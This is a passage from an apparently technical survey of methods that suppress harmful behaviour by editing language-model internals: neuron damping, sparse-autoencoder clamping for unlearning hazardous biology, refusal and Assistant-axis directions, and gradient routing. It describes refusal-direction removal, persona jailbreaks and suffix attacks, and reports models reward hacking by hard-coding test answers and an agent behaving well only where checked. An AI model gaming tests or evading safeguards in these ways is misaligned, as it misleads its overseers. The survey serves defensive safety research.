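| Falcon-40B | 39.5 | 24.3 | 38.9 | 7.39 | 7.63 | 7.38 |
| MPT-7B | 33.3 | 18.7 | 29.0 | 5.98 | 6.32 | 6.04 |
| MPT-30B | 39.2 | 24.0 | 34.1 | 5.72 | 5.98 | 5.78 |
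| Llama 2 7B | 37.9 | 21.8 | 13.1 | 5.98 | 7.96 | 7.92 |
| Mistral-7B | 38.0 | 17.3 | 10.3 | 6.24 | 6.96 | 6.78 |

AURA roughly halved toxicity in the best cases. Human raters compared pairs of continuations with and without AURA and found the AURA version less toxic in 35% of cases and more toxic in 14%. This check is useful because the toxicity classifier had also learned from Jigsaw comments. The raters also found the AURA version less coherent in 32% of cases and more coherent in 14%, a loss of coherence that perplexity on Wikipedia hardly shows. For Llama 2, the AURA version was less coherent half the time.

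The average score on five tests of reasoning and knowledge fell by at most 2.4 points, but some individual scores changed more. Falcon-7B's score on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, fell from 38.2% to 22.7%, while its score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose from 34.3% to 39.7%. Part of the TriviaQA loss came from the scoring method, which marked "The Orioles come from Baltimore" as wrong because the expected answer was just "Baltimore". Allowing for such answers reduced the loss from 15.5 points to about 9, which is still substantial for a filter aimed at insults.

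AURA also reduced toxicity when the model was instructed to be nasty. The researchers put 12 hostile instructions in front of the sentence openings given to Falcon-7B-instruct, a version trained to follow instructions. AURA roughly halved toxicity on average, and in most cases brought it below the model's 38.5% with no instruction and no filter. AURA did little against two of the instructions. One was to write in the style of a "combative, unethical, and foolish person", and toxicity fell only from 76.7% to 69.7%. AURA uses labelled examples to determine which neurons to suppress, and Suau and colleagues suggest that the toxic Jigsaw comments don't cover foolishness or a lack of ethics, so neurons linked to those traits kept their full values.

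### Why zeroing did worse

In MPT-7B, zeroing a few top-scoring neurons reduced toxicity slightly. After about 2,000 of the roughly 655,000 neurons that AURA considers had been zeroed, zeroing more raised both toxicity and perplexity. Zeroing every neuron with an AUROC above 0.5 pushed perplexity past 1,000, leaving the model unable to write usable text. Multiplying all of those neurons by the best single factor the researchers could find did the same. AURA acted on the same neurons but raised perplexity by only 0.34.

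The likely reason is that an AUROC above 0.5 is weak evidence that a particular neuron is linked to toxicity. With 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic comments, the scores of unrelated neurons would range from about 0.47 to 0.53 by chance, and half would be above 0.5. Zeroing removes these unrelated neurons along with the ones that matter. AURA multiplies the output of a neuron with a score of 0.53 by 0.94, and suppresses neurons strongly only when the evidence is strong. Suau and colleagues add that damped neurons, unlike zeroed ones, can still pass on information about the context.

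Halving the outputs of a tuned number of top-scoring neurons in MPT-7B reduced toxicity by a factor of 2.3 and raised perplexity by 0.92, compared with a factor of 1.8 and a rise of 0.34 for AURA. So a single multiplier works about as well as AURA if the neurons are chosen carefully for each model. Applying the multiplier to random neurons worsened perplexity and left toxicity almost unchanged, which is good evidence that the scoring picks out neurons that contribute to toxic text.

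The two exceptions in the table are the models with gated layers. In Mistral-7B, zeroing reduced toxicity to 10.3%, compared with 17.3% for AURA, and raised perplexity less. In Llama 2, zeroing also reduced toxicity more than AURA did, but it lowered scores on the reasoning tests by about four points. The researchers suggest that the gated architecture may explain these results and leave the question to future work. Gated layers have since become the norm, so AURA's clear advantage over zeroing on the older models may not carry over to current ones.

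AURA runs on every input, harmful or not. Suau and colleagues speculate that applying it only when a detector finds the unwanted behavior would preserve more of the model's abilities, but they did not test this.

### Images, whole layers and shortcuts

Models that accept images as well as text can be made to give harmful answers in more ways. *SGM* (Wang, MaungMaung and Echizen, 2025) applies AURA's formula directly to the layers where such a model processes image and text together. It scores neurons on 4,326 examples, half of them toxic and half rewritten to be harmless. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, SGM reduced the average rate of harmful answers from 45.0% to 4.5%. ECSO, a competing method that has the model judge its own answer and retry with a written description of the image, left the rate at 12% to 15%. ECSO also refused 40.7% of requests, compared with 0.2% for SGM.

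The researchers also used AURA multipliers computed from text alone in the same model. The harmful rate in that comparison was 6% with either these multipliers or SGM, but 161 of the 313 answers were shorter than 50 tokens with the text-only multipliers, compared with 3 with SGM. The model kept 78.7% of its score on a general test of image understanding with the text-only multipliers and 92.9% with SGM. A filter can therefore appear as safe as another but be much less useful if the examples used to build it don't resemble the inputs the model will process.

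SGM's other experiments show why the formula must apply only to neurons with an AUROC above 0.5. A neuron with an AUROC of 0.4 would get a multiplier of 1.2, which would amplify its output. When the researchers lowered the threshold to include such neurons, the rate of harmful outputs rose.

The tenfold reduction needs careful interpretation because the researchers say their evaluation focused mainly on explicit toxicity, although the test categories also include fraud, malware and physical harm. Their published sample prompts are instructions to describe a picture in profane or aggressive language. Preventing a model from using such language is different from preventing it from explaining how to write malware.

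*Where Does Toxicity Live?* (Beniwal and Singh, 2026) introduces Meow2X, a method that scales down the entire output of selected layers. It records each neuron's average activation on toxic and neutral prompts, adds up the absolute differences in each layer, and selects the layers with the largest totals. Unlike AUROC, this score depends on the scale of the activations. A neuron that averages 101 on toxic text and 100 on neutral text adds 1 to the total, while one that averages 0.5 and 0.1 adds only 0.4, even if the second separates the two kinds of text perfectly and the first barely does.

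The paper reports that the method reduced toxicity by an average of 25% across five models of one to three billion parameters. It also says that milder versions avoid damaging the model's language, but its measurements don't fully support this. In Llama 3.2 3B, strongly suppressing MLP layers raised perplexity from 12.96 to 135.37 on one dataset. An "adaptive" version, meant to scale each layer by how concentrated its toxic signal is, raised it from 13.56 to 139.30. Only a weaker, uniform version kept it down to 21.87. The paper leaves a comparison with AURA to future work, so it isn't clear what advantage scaling whole layers has over scaling neurons.

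Beniwal and Singh also tested TRNE, a permanent edit that changes the write vectors instead of the activations. It uses the average activations on toxic text, μ, and the difference between the layer's average output on toxic and neutral text, δ. TRNE subtracts a multiple of δ from each neuron's write vector, in proportion to that neuron's entry in μ. This removes some of the toxic difference from the layer's output when an input's activations resemble μ, and has no effect when they have nothing in common with it. Activations on ordinary text probably do resemble μ, though, since the toxic and neutral examples were paraphrases of each other. In TinyLlama, a moderate edit reduced the share of outputs that one safety classifier flagged from 44.6% to 29.8%, and perplexity rose from 17.59 to 19.45. In Llama 3.2 3B, a much stronger edit reduced flagged outputs from 39.8% to zero, but raised perplexity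 from 22 to 9,297. The toxic outputs disappeared only because the model no longer produced meaningful text, so a toxicity score means little without a measure of whether the model still works.

Measured toxicity also depends on the classifier used. Before any edit, one classifier flagged 4.4% of TinyLlama's outputs and the other flagged 44.6%. After edits to attention layers, toxicity could rise according to one classifier and fall according to the other.

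Researchers have also removed neurons to improve a model's accuracy. In *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models*, Ali, Katz and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons that make a model confident for bad reasons, such as a keyword that happened to go with one answer in the training data. They used integrated gradients to find the neurons with the most influence on the model's top answer, averaged over ten examples. Then they tried deleting 5% to 40% of the neurons in a single layer, starting with the most influential, and kept the layer and percentage that gave the best accuracy. This raised Llama 2 7B Chat's accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 44.90% to 49.68%. Deleting random neurons generally didn't help.

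This result lends some support to the idea that a network can work better without some of its most influential neurons. But in many layers the top-scoring neurons were essential, and deleting them made the model worse. The gradient score measured only how much influence a neuron had, so Ali and colleagues had to try deleting neurons to find out whether that influence was good or bad. Even the lightest setting deletes about 550 of the 11,008 neurons in a Llama 2 7B layer, which is not an especially small change. Ali and colleagues could judge each attempt by counting correct answers to multiple-choice questions. Someone removing a harmful function would also have to check everything the model should still be able to do.

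### Circuits for grammar and geography

The strongest evidence that small sets of neurons can carry out a function comes from harmless tasks. Arora and colleagues used a verb-agreement test on Llama 3.1 8B to look for circuits, sets of units that account for a particular behavior. They measured the model's preference m, the score of the correct verb minus the score of the wrong one, in four cases: the full model, the circuit with all other units held at their averages, the rest of the model with the circuit held at its averages, and everything held at its averages.

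faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_full − m_none)

completeness = (m_rest − m_none) / (m_full − m_none)

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1, because it performs the whole function alone, and a completeness of 0, because nothing outside it can perform any of the function. Suppose the preference is 5 for the full model and 1 with everything set to its average. If the circuit alone reaches 4.6, its faithfulness is 0.9. If the rest of the model reaches 1.4 without the circuit, the completeness is 0.1. Completeness matters more for filtering, because it measures how much of the function remains when the circuit is removed.

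The researchers had used integrated gradients to find circuits that were about 100 times smaller before the down projection than after it. They then switched to RelP, a faster attribution method that treats each nonlinear step as a fixed multiplication at its current value, so it needs only one backward pass through the network. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, and neurons did as well as sparse autoencoder features. The researchers count a neuron at two positions in a sentence as two units, so the figure of 200 refers to neurons at particular positions in a short, fixed sentence pattern.

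To test a task with several steps, the researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They used RelP to pick out 257 neurons, then chose by hand 23 whose automatically generated descriptions seemed especially meaningful. They sorted these into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They then steered each group by multiplying its activations by a factor between −4 and 4. Steering changed the model's top answer for every group except "state", and the changes fitted the descriptions. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for example, the model named the capital of a different state.

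The layer-23 neuron that could flip most answers from the capital to the state was in the "say a capital" group and had the description "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals". Its importance would be hard to guess from that description, which covers what activates the neuron. Only the steering experiment revealed how strongly the neuron affects the model's answers.

Grammar and geography are easier to study than harmful functions, in ways that affect the result. Verb agreement has one right form and one wrong one, so the researchers could measure the model's preference by subtracting the wrong form's score from the right form's. Instructions for making a poison run to hundreds of words and can be written in countless ways, so there is no single wrong word to compare against. Faithfulness and completeness also measure only the chosen task, so a capital-city circuit could score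 perfectly on both even if removing it ruined the model's ability to answer chemistry questions.

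## Suppressing learned features and directions instead of neurons

Arora and colleagues could steer Llama's answers about state capitals with 23 neurons, but they picked those neurons partly because their descriptions made sense. Many neurons have no sensible description. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Zeroing this neuron to suppress HTTP requests in a cyberattack would also disturb the model's Korean. Researchers who regard such neurons as typical want to filter units learned from the activations instead. Some use features from an SAE's dictionary, and others use a single direction sought for a specific purpose.

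Bricken and colleagues tried to train a network whose neurons each mean one thing, but neurons still responded to unrelated things even when only one could be active at a time. They explain why using a network with a single neuron that is either on or off. Its text comes in four equally common kinds, A, B, C and D, each with its own correct next word. If the neuron turns on only for A, the network predicts the next word with certainty for A and splits its prediction among three words the rest of the time, so its average loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron turns on for A and B, the network always splits its prediction between two words, and its loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training lowers the loss, so it favors the neuron that responds to two kinds of text. In larger networks, superposition (features sharing neurons) adds to the problem.

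### Encoding, clamping and decoding

An SAE leaves the network as it is and rewrites its activations. Let x be the list of activations in one layer at one token. The encoder computes a strength for each feature:

fᵢ = ReLU( W_e (x − b_d) + b_e )ᵢ

The decoder adds up the features' directions, each weighted by its strength:

x̂ = b_d + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Each direction dᵢ has length 1 and one entry per neuron. Training sets the directions, the matrix W_e and the two constant vectors b_d and b_e so as to minimise

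‖x − x̂‖² + λ (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the squared error of the copy x̂. The second penalizes active features, and λ sets the balance between the two. There are usually more features than neurons, so without the penalty many mixtures of features would reproduce x equally well. The penalty favors a mixture in which most features are zero. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features for a layer of 512 neurons, using 8 billion activation vectors, and studied one with 4,096 features in detail.

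To clamp feature j at a value c, a filter goes through four steps:

1. It encodes x into the strengths f₁ to fₘ.
2. It replaces fⱼ with c.
3. It decodes the altered strengths.
4. It adds back the reconstruction error, e = x − x̂.

Suppose a toy layer has two neurons and three features, with directions d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8), and b_d is zero. For an input with activations (2.3, 1.5), the encoder returns strengths of 1, 0 and 2. These decode to (2.2, 1.6), so the error is (0.1, −0.1). If feature 3 is harmful, setting its strength to 0 changes the decoder's output to (1, 0), and adding the error gives (1.1, −0.1). Zeroing neuron 1 instead would give (0, 1.5), which removes feature 1 but leaves feature 3's contribution to neuron 2 unchanged.

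The features that the filter left alone cancel out between steps 3 and 4, so the whole procedure reduces to

x′ = x + (c − fⱼ) dⱼ

This has the same form as the shift for a single neuron, (a′ − a)w, but dⱼ can point in any direction across the neurons, and an encoder, instead of the network, computes the strength fⱼ.

Adding the error back in step 4 keeps the filter from replacing the real activations with an imperfect copy at every token, including tokens where the harmful feature is inactive and needs no clamping. But it also restores everything the dictionary failed to capture. If part of a dangerous skill is in the error, changing feature values will not remove that part.

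The first public demonstration of such a clamp strengthened a feature. In May 2024, the AI company Anthropic put a version of its model Claude 3 Sonnet online for 24 hours as a research demo (Anthropic, *Golden Gate Claude*, 2024). Its researchers had found a combination of neurons that activates on any mention or picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. When they strengthened this feature, Anthropic reported, the model's replies began to focus on the bridge. When the programmer Simon Willison asked for names for a pet pelican, the first suggestion was "Golden Gate" (Willison, *Golden Gate Claude*, 2024). The feature came from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), whose largest dictionary had 34 million features, learned from the residual stream at the model's middle layer.

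The demo showed that turning up a feature in a commercial model can change what the model talks about. A safety filter has to prevent a behavior by turning a feature down, which works only if the behavior depends on that feature. Even when turning up a feature is enough to cause a behavior, a dictionary of millions of features may well contain others that can also cause it.

### Clamping features to remove hazardous knowledge

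The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions, 1,273 of them on biology, used as a proxy measure of dangerous knowledge. Researchers use it to test unlearning, the removal of specific knowledge from a model. It comes with two collections of biology texts, a "forget" set covering hazardous material and a "retain" set covering safe biology.

In *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) looked for features that fire often on the forget texts and rarely on the retain texts. Whenever one of these features was active in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, they clamped it to a negative value. Clamping to zero was ineffective. Clamping many features at once had side effects at least as large as those of Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), a retraining method that scrambles the model's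 internal states on the forget texts and keeps them stable on other text.

Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, tried to reduce the side effects by making the clamp fire less often. They worked on the version of Gemma 2 2B without chat training, with an SAE of about 16,000 features at layer 7. First they discarded every feature that fired on more than a small fraction of the retain text, for example 0.01% of tokens. From the rest they kept the few that fired most often on the forget text. They then compared two rules:

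- Clamp Prime sets each of five selected features to −300 when it rises above a threshold slightly higher than zero.
- Refusal Clamp watches ten selected features. If any of them exceeds 0.05, it sets a single different feature to −500, one that an automatic labelling service had linked to refusals.

Khoriaty and colleagues report that at most 19% of the features ever reached exactly zero on their data. A rule that fires on anything above zero would therefore fire all the time, which is why the thresholds are raised. The scarcity of zeros is surprising in an SAE, since its training pushes features towards zero.

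| Method | Accuracy on hazardous biology | Accuracy on other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 58.60% | 57.10% |
| RMU | 31.50% | 58.34% |
| Clamp Prime | 29.85% | 55.17% |
| Refusal Clamp | 27.18% | 53.52% |

Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. Refusal Clamp removed nearly all of the model's advantage over guessing on the hazardous biology questions and lowered accuracy on the other subjects by 3.6 points. Khoriaty and colleagues combine the two columns into one score, R on the other subjects times (1 − R on hazardous biology), where R is the share of above-chance accuracy the model keeps, capped at 1. Refusal Clamp scores 0.823 and RMU 0.807. Refusal Clamp's lead depends on this weighting of the two goals, since RMU lost nothing on the other subjects and Refusal Clamp lost about 12% of the model's above-chance accuracy there.

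The "other subjects" are also an easy test. The retained accuracy is an average over high-school history, high-school geography, human aging and college computer science from MMLU, none of which is close to virology. A filter could do well on them even if it made the model useless to microbiology students, whom a conditional clamp is supposed to spare.

It is unclear why Refusal Clamp works, because pushing a refusal feature far below zero should make refusals less likely. When the researchers optimised a 32-token nonsense suffix to force a dangerous answer out of the filtered model, the model produced gibberish. Perhaps the feature's label matters little, and a push of 500 in almost any direction would wreck the model's answers once the trigger has fired. Clamping a random feature to −500 would test this. If that worked as well, the interpretable part of the method would be its detector,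 and the clamping would be closer to shutting the model off.

The suffix attack's failure is also little evidence that the method is robust. The attack failed against RMU too, and Khoriaty and colleagues take this as a sign that it was weak, since earlier work had shown that attackers with enough computing power can defeat established unlearning methods. Like other conditional filters, the method suits only models whose weights stay private.

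### Are features worth the trouble?

In 2025 two groups found that SAEs did worse than much simpler tools. Wu, Arora and colleagues built *AxBench* to compare ways of detecting concepts in Gemma 2 models and steering the models towards them. SAEs weren't competitive in either task. For steering, a judge model scored whether the answer contained the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent. Prompting worked best, followed by fine-tuning. For detection, simple methods such as the difference between average activations worked best.

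In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues. The team tried to detect harmful requests, including kinds missing from the training data. A probe on the raw activations did this almost perfectly. Probes on SAE features generalized clearly worse, and the team lowered the priority of its SAE research. The test covered only detection, but a conditional clamp also uses a detector. The finding suggests that Khoriaty and colleagues might get a better trigger from an ordinary probe than from their ten features.

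How well steering works depends partly on which features people choose. *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) separates features that reflect the model's input from features that affect its output, and finds that few do both strongly. Researchers mostly select features by the text that activates them, so they often steer with one that has little effect on the output. When Arad and colleagues discarded such features, steering improved two to three times, enough to compete with methods trained on labelled examples. The geography test showed the same problem with neurons.

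This reply justifies using features to steer towards a concept, but it probably doesn't extend to suppression, where the filter has to find every feature that supports a behavior rather than just one that can produce it. The dictionary also still requires the same resources, even though the aim may be to control a single property.

### Removing or limiting a direction

Clamping a feature and adding the error back moves the activations along one direction. A developer who cares about one property can look for that direction without a dictionary. A common method is the difference in means, which subtracts the average activations on harmless examples from the average on harmful ones and divides the result by its length to give a vector v of length 1. For a state h of the residual stream, the projection p = ⟨h, v⟩ (the sum of the products of matching entries) measures how far h lies along v.

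Projection removal sets p to zero and leaves everything at right angles to v alone. To derive the rule, suppose the filter subtracts some multiple k of v. The new projection is

⟨h − kv, v⟩ = ⟨h, v⟩ − k⟨v, v⟩ = p − k

because ⟨v, v⟩ = 1. This is zero when k = p, so the rule is

h′ = h − pv

If v is (0.6, 0.8) and h is (4, 3), then p is 4.8 and h′ is (1.12, −0.84). In matrix form, h′ = (I − vvᵀ)h, where I is the identity matrix. Developers can therefore build the removal into the weights by multiplying every matrix whose output is added to the stream by I − vvᵀ.

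Other operations move the projection to a different value. The table shows their effect on a token with a high projection and a token with a low one.

| Operation | New projection | Token with p = 4.8 | Token with p = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Addition of s = −2 | p + s | 2.8 | −1.0 |
| Cap at τ = 2 | the smaller of p and τ | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Floor at τ = 2 | the larger of p and τ | 4.8 | 2.0 |

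Removal has the same weakness as zero ablation, in that zero may be an unusual value. If harmless text has an average projection of 5 and harmful text has an average of 8, removal sets both to zero, well outside the normal range. A cap at 6 would lower the projection of harmful text and leave most harmless text unchanged. However, a cap, like clipping, can't be built into the weights.

The best-known use of projection removal makes models less safe. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) removed one direction from chat models, which then stopped refusing harmful requests. In *Jailbreak Antidote*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) strengthen refusal instead. They find the direction along which a model's internal states vary most at the last token of harmless and harmful prompts. In the deeper layers of Llama 3.1 8B, the states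 for jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) lay between those for harmless and harmful prompts. The method adds a multiple of the direction to move the states for jailbreaks back towards refusal. A larger multiple also makes the model refuse more harmless requests that look borderline.

Shen and colleagues report that changing only the 5% of coordinates with the largest entries in the direction works about as well as changing all of them. They tested the method on nine models and ten attacks, and concluded that safety information is sparsely distributed. The result may instead come from how the direction is computed, because a method that finds the direction of greatest variation will give large entries to the residual stream's few extreme coordinates, whatever they represent.

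### A floor under the Assistant persona

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied a direction that isn't tied to a particular harm. They asked three open models to play 275 characters, from *consultant* to *ghost*, and to answer 240 questions as each. They averaged the internal states for each character and did the same for the model answering as itself. The Assistant Axis is the default average minus the average over all the characters, so it points towards the helpful assistant that developers train a chat model to be.

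A model's position on this axis loosely predicts whether it will give harmful answers. Lu and colleagues had Qwen 3 32B answer a first question in character and then asked it something harmful. The further the first answer lay from the Assistant, the more often the second was harmful, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Distance isn't harmful in itself, since *angel* and *demon* lie about equally far from the Assistant but the demon gave more harmful answers. Models also drifted away without any attack when simulated users talked about their emotional problems or pressed the model about its own consciousness. Requests for code or editing kept the models close to the Assistant.

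To stop the drift, Lu and colleagues use what they call activation capping:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Despite its name, the filter sets a floor. If the projection is above τ, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If τ is 2 and the projection is −1, the minimum is −3, so the filter adds 3v and raises the projection to 2. The filter therefore limits movement away from the Assistant but not toward it. This is an unusual kind of suppression because it restores a missing amount of something that normally accompanies harmless answers, rather than removing a harmful unit.

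A floor at one layer did too little, so the researchers tried ranges of neighboring layers and several thresholds. The best settings covered layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. In both models, τ was the 25th percentile of the projections in the character data. According to the paper, the average Assistant answer falls near the same value. This is puzzling because the default Assistant sits near one extreme of the characters, so its average should be at a much higher percentile, unless the percentiles are counted from the Assistant's end. The difference matters because a floor at the Assistant's own average would alter a large share of ordinary answers, whereas one at the lower quartile of mostly role-played text would seldom change them.

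The main test used 1,100 persona-based jailbreaks, which instruct the model to play someone willing to help with a harmful request. Without a filter, these succeeded 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model. The same requests without a persona got harmful answers 0.5% to 4.5% of the time. The floor cut the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60%. This is a large effect for a change to one direction, but if the cut were the same for every model, roughly 26% to 35% of the jailbreaks would still work.

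The researchers found no overall loss on four benchmarks: IFEval for following instructions, MMLU Pro for knowledge, GSM8k for arithmetic problems and EQ-Bench for emotional intelligence. Some settings even scored slightly higher than the unfiltered model. They included EQ-Bench because they suspected the floor might weaken soft skills. None of the four measures fiction or role-play, which a floor on this axis would most directly restrict. Requests for a specific authorial voice were among the messages that moved models away from the Assistant. Lu and colleagues chose their settings using results on these same jailbreaks and benchmarks, so the 60% figure may be somewhat optimistic.

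They did check the chosen settings on separate conversations. In one, a simulated user in distress grew attached to Llama and said they wanted to leave the world behind, and the unfiltered model endorsed the idea. Given the same user messages with the floor in place, the model identified signs of serious distress and suggested contact with other people. In another, Qwen still agreed to play a broker of inside information but refused or redirected the user to legal alternatives. A keyword filter would not easily catch the first case, because each message is ordinary and the harm builds up over the conversation. It is unclear whether the method works on current commercial systems, since all the models tested were open-weight and either had no reasoning training or had their reasoning switched off.

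### A cap on reward hacking

A model hacks its reward when it scores well on a test without doing what the test is meant to check. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, 2026) studied this in Qwen3.5-27B on programming tasks with deliberately corrupted tests. The model could pass only by cheating, for example by hard-coding answers for the faulty cases. An honest model would submit a correct program even though that program would fail the tests.

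Their direction comes from transcripts in which a judge model marked sentences where Qwen commits to a hack and sentences where it declines one. For each kind, they took the average activations on those sentences minus the average on the rest of the same transcript, which gives v_hack and v_decline. They scaled both to length 1, subtracted v_decline from v_hack, and scaled the result to length 1 to get the direction u. The subtraction matters because the two vectors overlap, with a cosine of 0.35. Both kinds of sentence tend to come when the model is about to act, so a direction built from v_hack alone would partly track whether the model is about to act.

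They intervened at layer 35 on every token of the model's reasoning, where the projection onto u separated hacking from declining best. With p = ⟨h, u⟩, the cap is

h ← h − max(0, p − τ) u

This filter sets a maximum, whereas the Assistant floor sets a minimum. Here u points towards the harmful behavior, and the filter removes any activation along u above τ. The table gives results on 30 tasks, with two attempts at each. The last column shows how often the model solved the original, uncorrupted versions.

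| Intervention | Hacked | Submitted honestly | Solved the originals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 60% | 75% |
| Cap at τ = 0 | 10% | 67% | 75% |
| Cap at τ = −4 | 5% | 78% | 77% |
| Cap at τ = −8 | 3% | 72% | 77% |
| Cap at τ = −12 | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| Subtracting 4u everywhere | 2% | 88% | 70% |
| Adding an optimised vector, strength 16 | 0% | 92% | 82% |
| Instructions against hacking in the prompt | 2% | 78% | 77% |

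The drop in hacking is clear even with 60 attempts per row, but the differences in solved tasks are too uncertain to show whether any intervention helped or hurt the model's programming. The 90% interval for the unfiltered model's solve rate runs from 65% to 83%.

Capping did no better here than subtracting the same amount everywhere. Meek and colleagues still defend it because it changes fewer tokens, changes them less, and keeps the activations inside a known range, which should lower the risk of side effects that nobody thought to test for. I find this reasonable as a design argument, but their benchmarks don't yet show the benefit.

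The most effective vector was also the hardest to interpret. The researchers trained it by gradient descent to make refusals to cheat more likely and hacking sentences less likely. To interpret each vector, they listed the output words it promotes. These included "trick" and "disguise" for u, but were mostly digits for the optimised vector. A filter may not need an interpretable vector to work, but without one its other effects are harder to predict.

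Even u isn't as specific as its name suggests. Subtracting it partly pushes the model to finish the task, because a model that declines to hack usually submits soon afterwards, so some of the extra honest submissions may come from that push. When Meek and colleagues had the model write short stories in which telling the truth would cost the hero something, steering towards u made the heroes lie more, and steering away made them somewhat more honest. So although u was learned from programming transcripts, it represents something broader, perhaps deception in general. This would help explain why subtracting u also reduced hacking on everyday writing tasks, from 42% to 28%, once the researchers had adjusted the strength for the new kind of text.

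The last row of the table shows that a written instruction did about as well as most of the vectors, which weakens the case for the whole approach. Meek and colleagues reply that prompts are fragile. When they added a sentence to the task telling the model to ignore any rule that kept it from passing the tests, most of the instruction's benefit disappeared. They didn't test the capped model with the same sentence, so the claim that steering would hold up better is plausible but untested.

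### Restoring the reading without the behavior

Filtering a direction works only if changing the projection onto it also changes the behavior, which may not happen if the projection merely reflects that behavior. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where changing the projection did not change the behavior.

Researchers studied how a model's manner changes over long programming sessions. At chosen points in a real session, they copied the conversation, asked the model an unrelated question in the copy, such as its favorite programming language, and then discarded the copy. A model typically answers that it has no preferences in a fresh chat, but after hours of debugging it may say Python. A judge model scored each answer from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully like the assistant). Qwen 3 32B's answers scored 0.47 points lower on average after real session text than after meaningless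 filler, and the gap appeared in all 57 sessions.

Ding and colleagues then used the Assistant Axis that Lu and colleagues had published for this model. They measured how far the projection at layer 32 had fallen during a session and added 0, 0.5, 1 or 1.5 times that amount back at every token. Adding more necessarily raised the projection, which returned to the range of a fresh chat. But the judged scores of the answers tended to fall as the projection rose, with a correlation of −0.80. Four multiples are too few to conclude much from the negative sign.

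One possible reason is that the session text was still in the context, so layers after the 32nd could read it through attention and restore what the filter had offset. Another is that the axis, which was built from characters such as ghosts and consultants, may have little to do with whether a model admits to liking Python. Filtering a well-labelled neuron can also leave an answer unchanged.

The result doesn't refute Lu and colleagues' findings, because Ding and colleagues measured a change of tone, while the Assistant floor was meant to prevent harmful answers. Ding and colleagues also added a fixed amount at one layer, whereas Lu and colleagues found they needed to intervene at several layers at once. Nobody has reported the direct comparison, which would apply a floor to layers 46 to 53 of Qwen 3 32B during a long programming session.

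## Training networks so that a harmful function can be removed

Neuron scores, feature dictionaries and directions are ways to find where a function is located in a network that has already been trained. A developer who controls the training can choose the location beforehand. For example, if everything the network learns about virology is confined to 64 chosen neurons, deleting those neurons should remove that knowledge.

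### Routing what the network learns

Training changes each weight according to its gradient, the rate at which the prediction error changes as the weight changes. If a program sets a weight's gradient to zero for some piece of text, the weight learns nothing from that text. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, used this to control which parts of a network learn from which data. One of their tests removed stories about trees from a model with 28 million parameters that they trained on children's stories:

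1. They labelled every story containing "forest", "tree" or "woodland", about a fifth of the data.
2. They added new neurons with random weights to some of the layers.
3. They trained the whole network from scratch. Old and new neurons both helped to predict every token, but on chosen tokens of the labelled stories the old neurons in those layers learned more slowly, not at all, or even in reverse.
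4. They deleted the new neurons and briefly retrained the model on the other stories to repair the damage.

An alternative to routing is to filter the data by leaving the labelled stories out of training. When Cloud and colleagues labelled all the tree stories, removal by filtering was the hardest to undo. When they labelled only some of them, routing removed more than filtering, even after they retrained both models on 64 tree stories. However, routing more text made the model worse at predicting the other stories.

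Their test on a model with 0.7 billion parameters gave less clear results. They routed 20 tokens, such as "virus", "RNA" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting these neurons at first raised the loss by 1.69 on hazardous biology text and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. After a short retraining on web text and then on two biology examples, the loss was 0.18 above its original level on biology text and 0.03 above it on web text, a selective but small effect.

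Routing can also separate behaviors. Cloud and colleagues trained a simulated agent to walk to a diamond on a five-by-five grid and avoid a ghost, in a setting where the trainer could check only some of the outcomes. An agent trained with ordinary rewards learned to avoid the ghost where the trainer could check and to seek it elsewhere. Routing placed the two behaviors in separate parts of the network, and using only the diamond part gave a better agent even when the trainer could check just 1% of the squares. The experiment was far simpler than training a language model, but it addressed a kind of problem that filtering a text collection can't.

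### Why unlabelled text ends up in the same place

Routing can beat filtering even though both use the same labels. Cloud and colleagues explain this by absorption, in which the removable neurons also pick up what the network learns from related but unlabelled text.

In a toy example, a network should output 1 on tree stories. Its output is r + f, where r comes from the ordinary neurons and f from the removable ones. Both start at 0 and change in proportion to the error, 1 − r − f. On labelled stories only f may change, so it rises to, say, 0.8 while r stays at 0. On an unlabelled tree story that follows, the error is only 0.2, and both parts rise equally, to r = 0.1 and f = 0.9. Deleting the removable neurons then leaves an output of 0.1. If the labelled stories are instead filtered out of the training data, there is no f, so the error on the unlabelled story is 1 and r rises to 1. In real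 training, labelled and unlabelled stories are mixed, so r will rise more before f is large enough to reduce the error.

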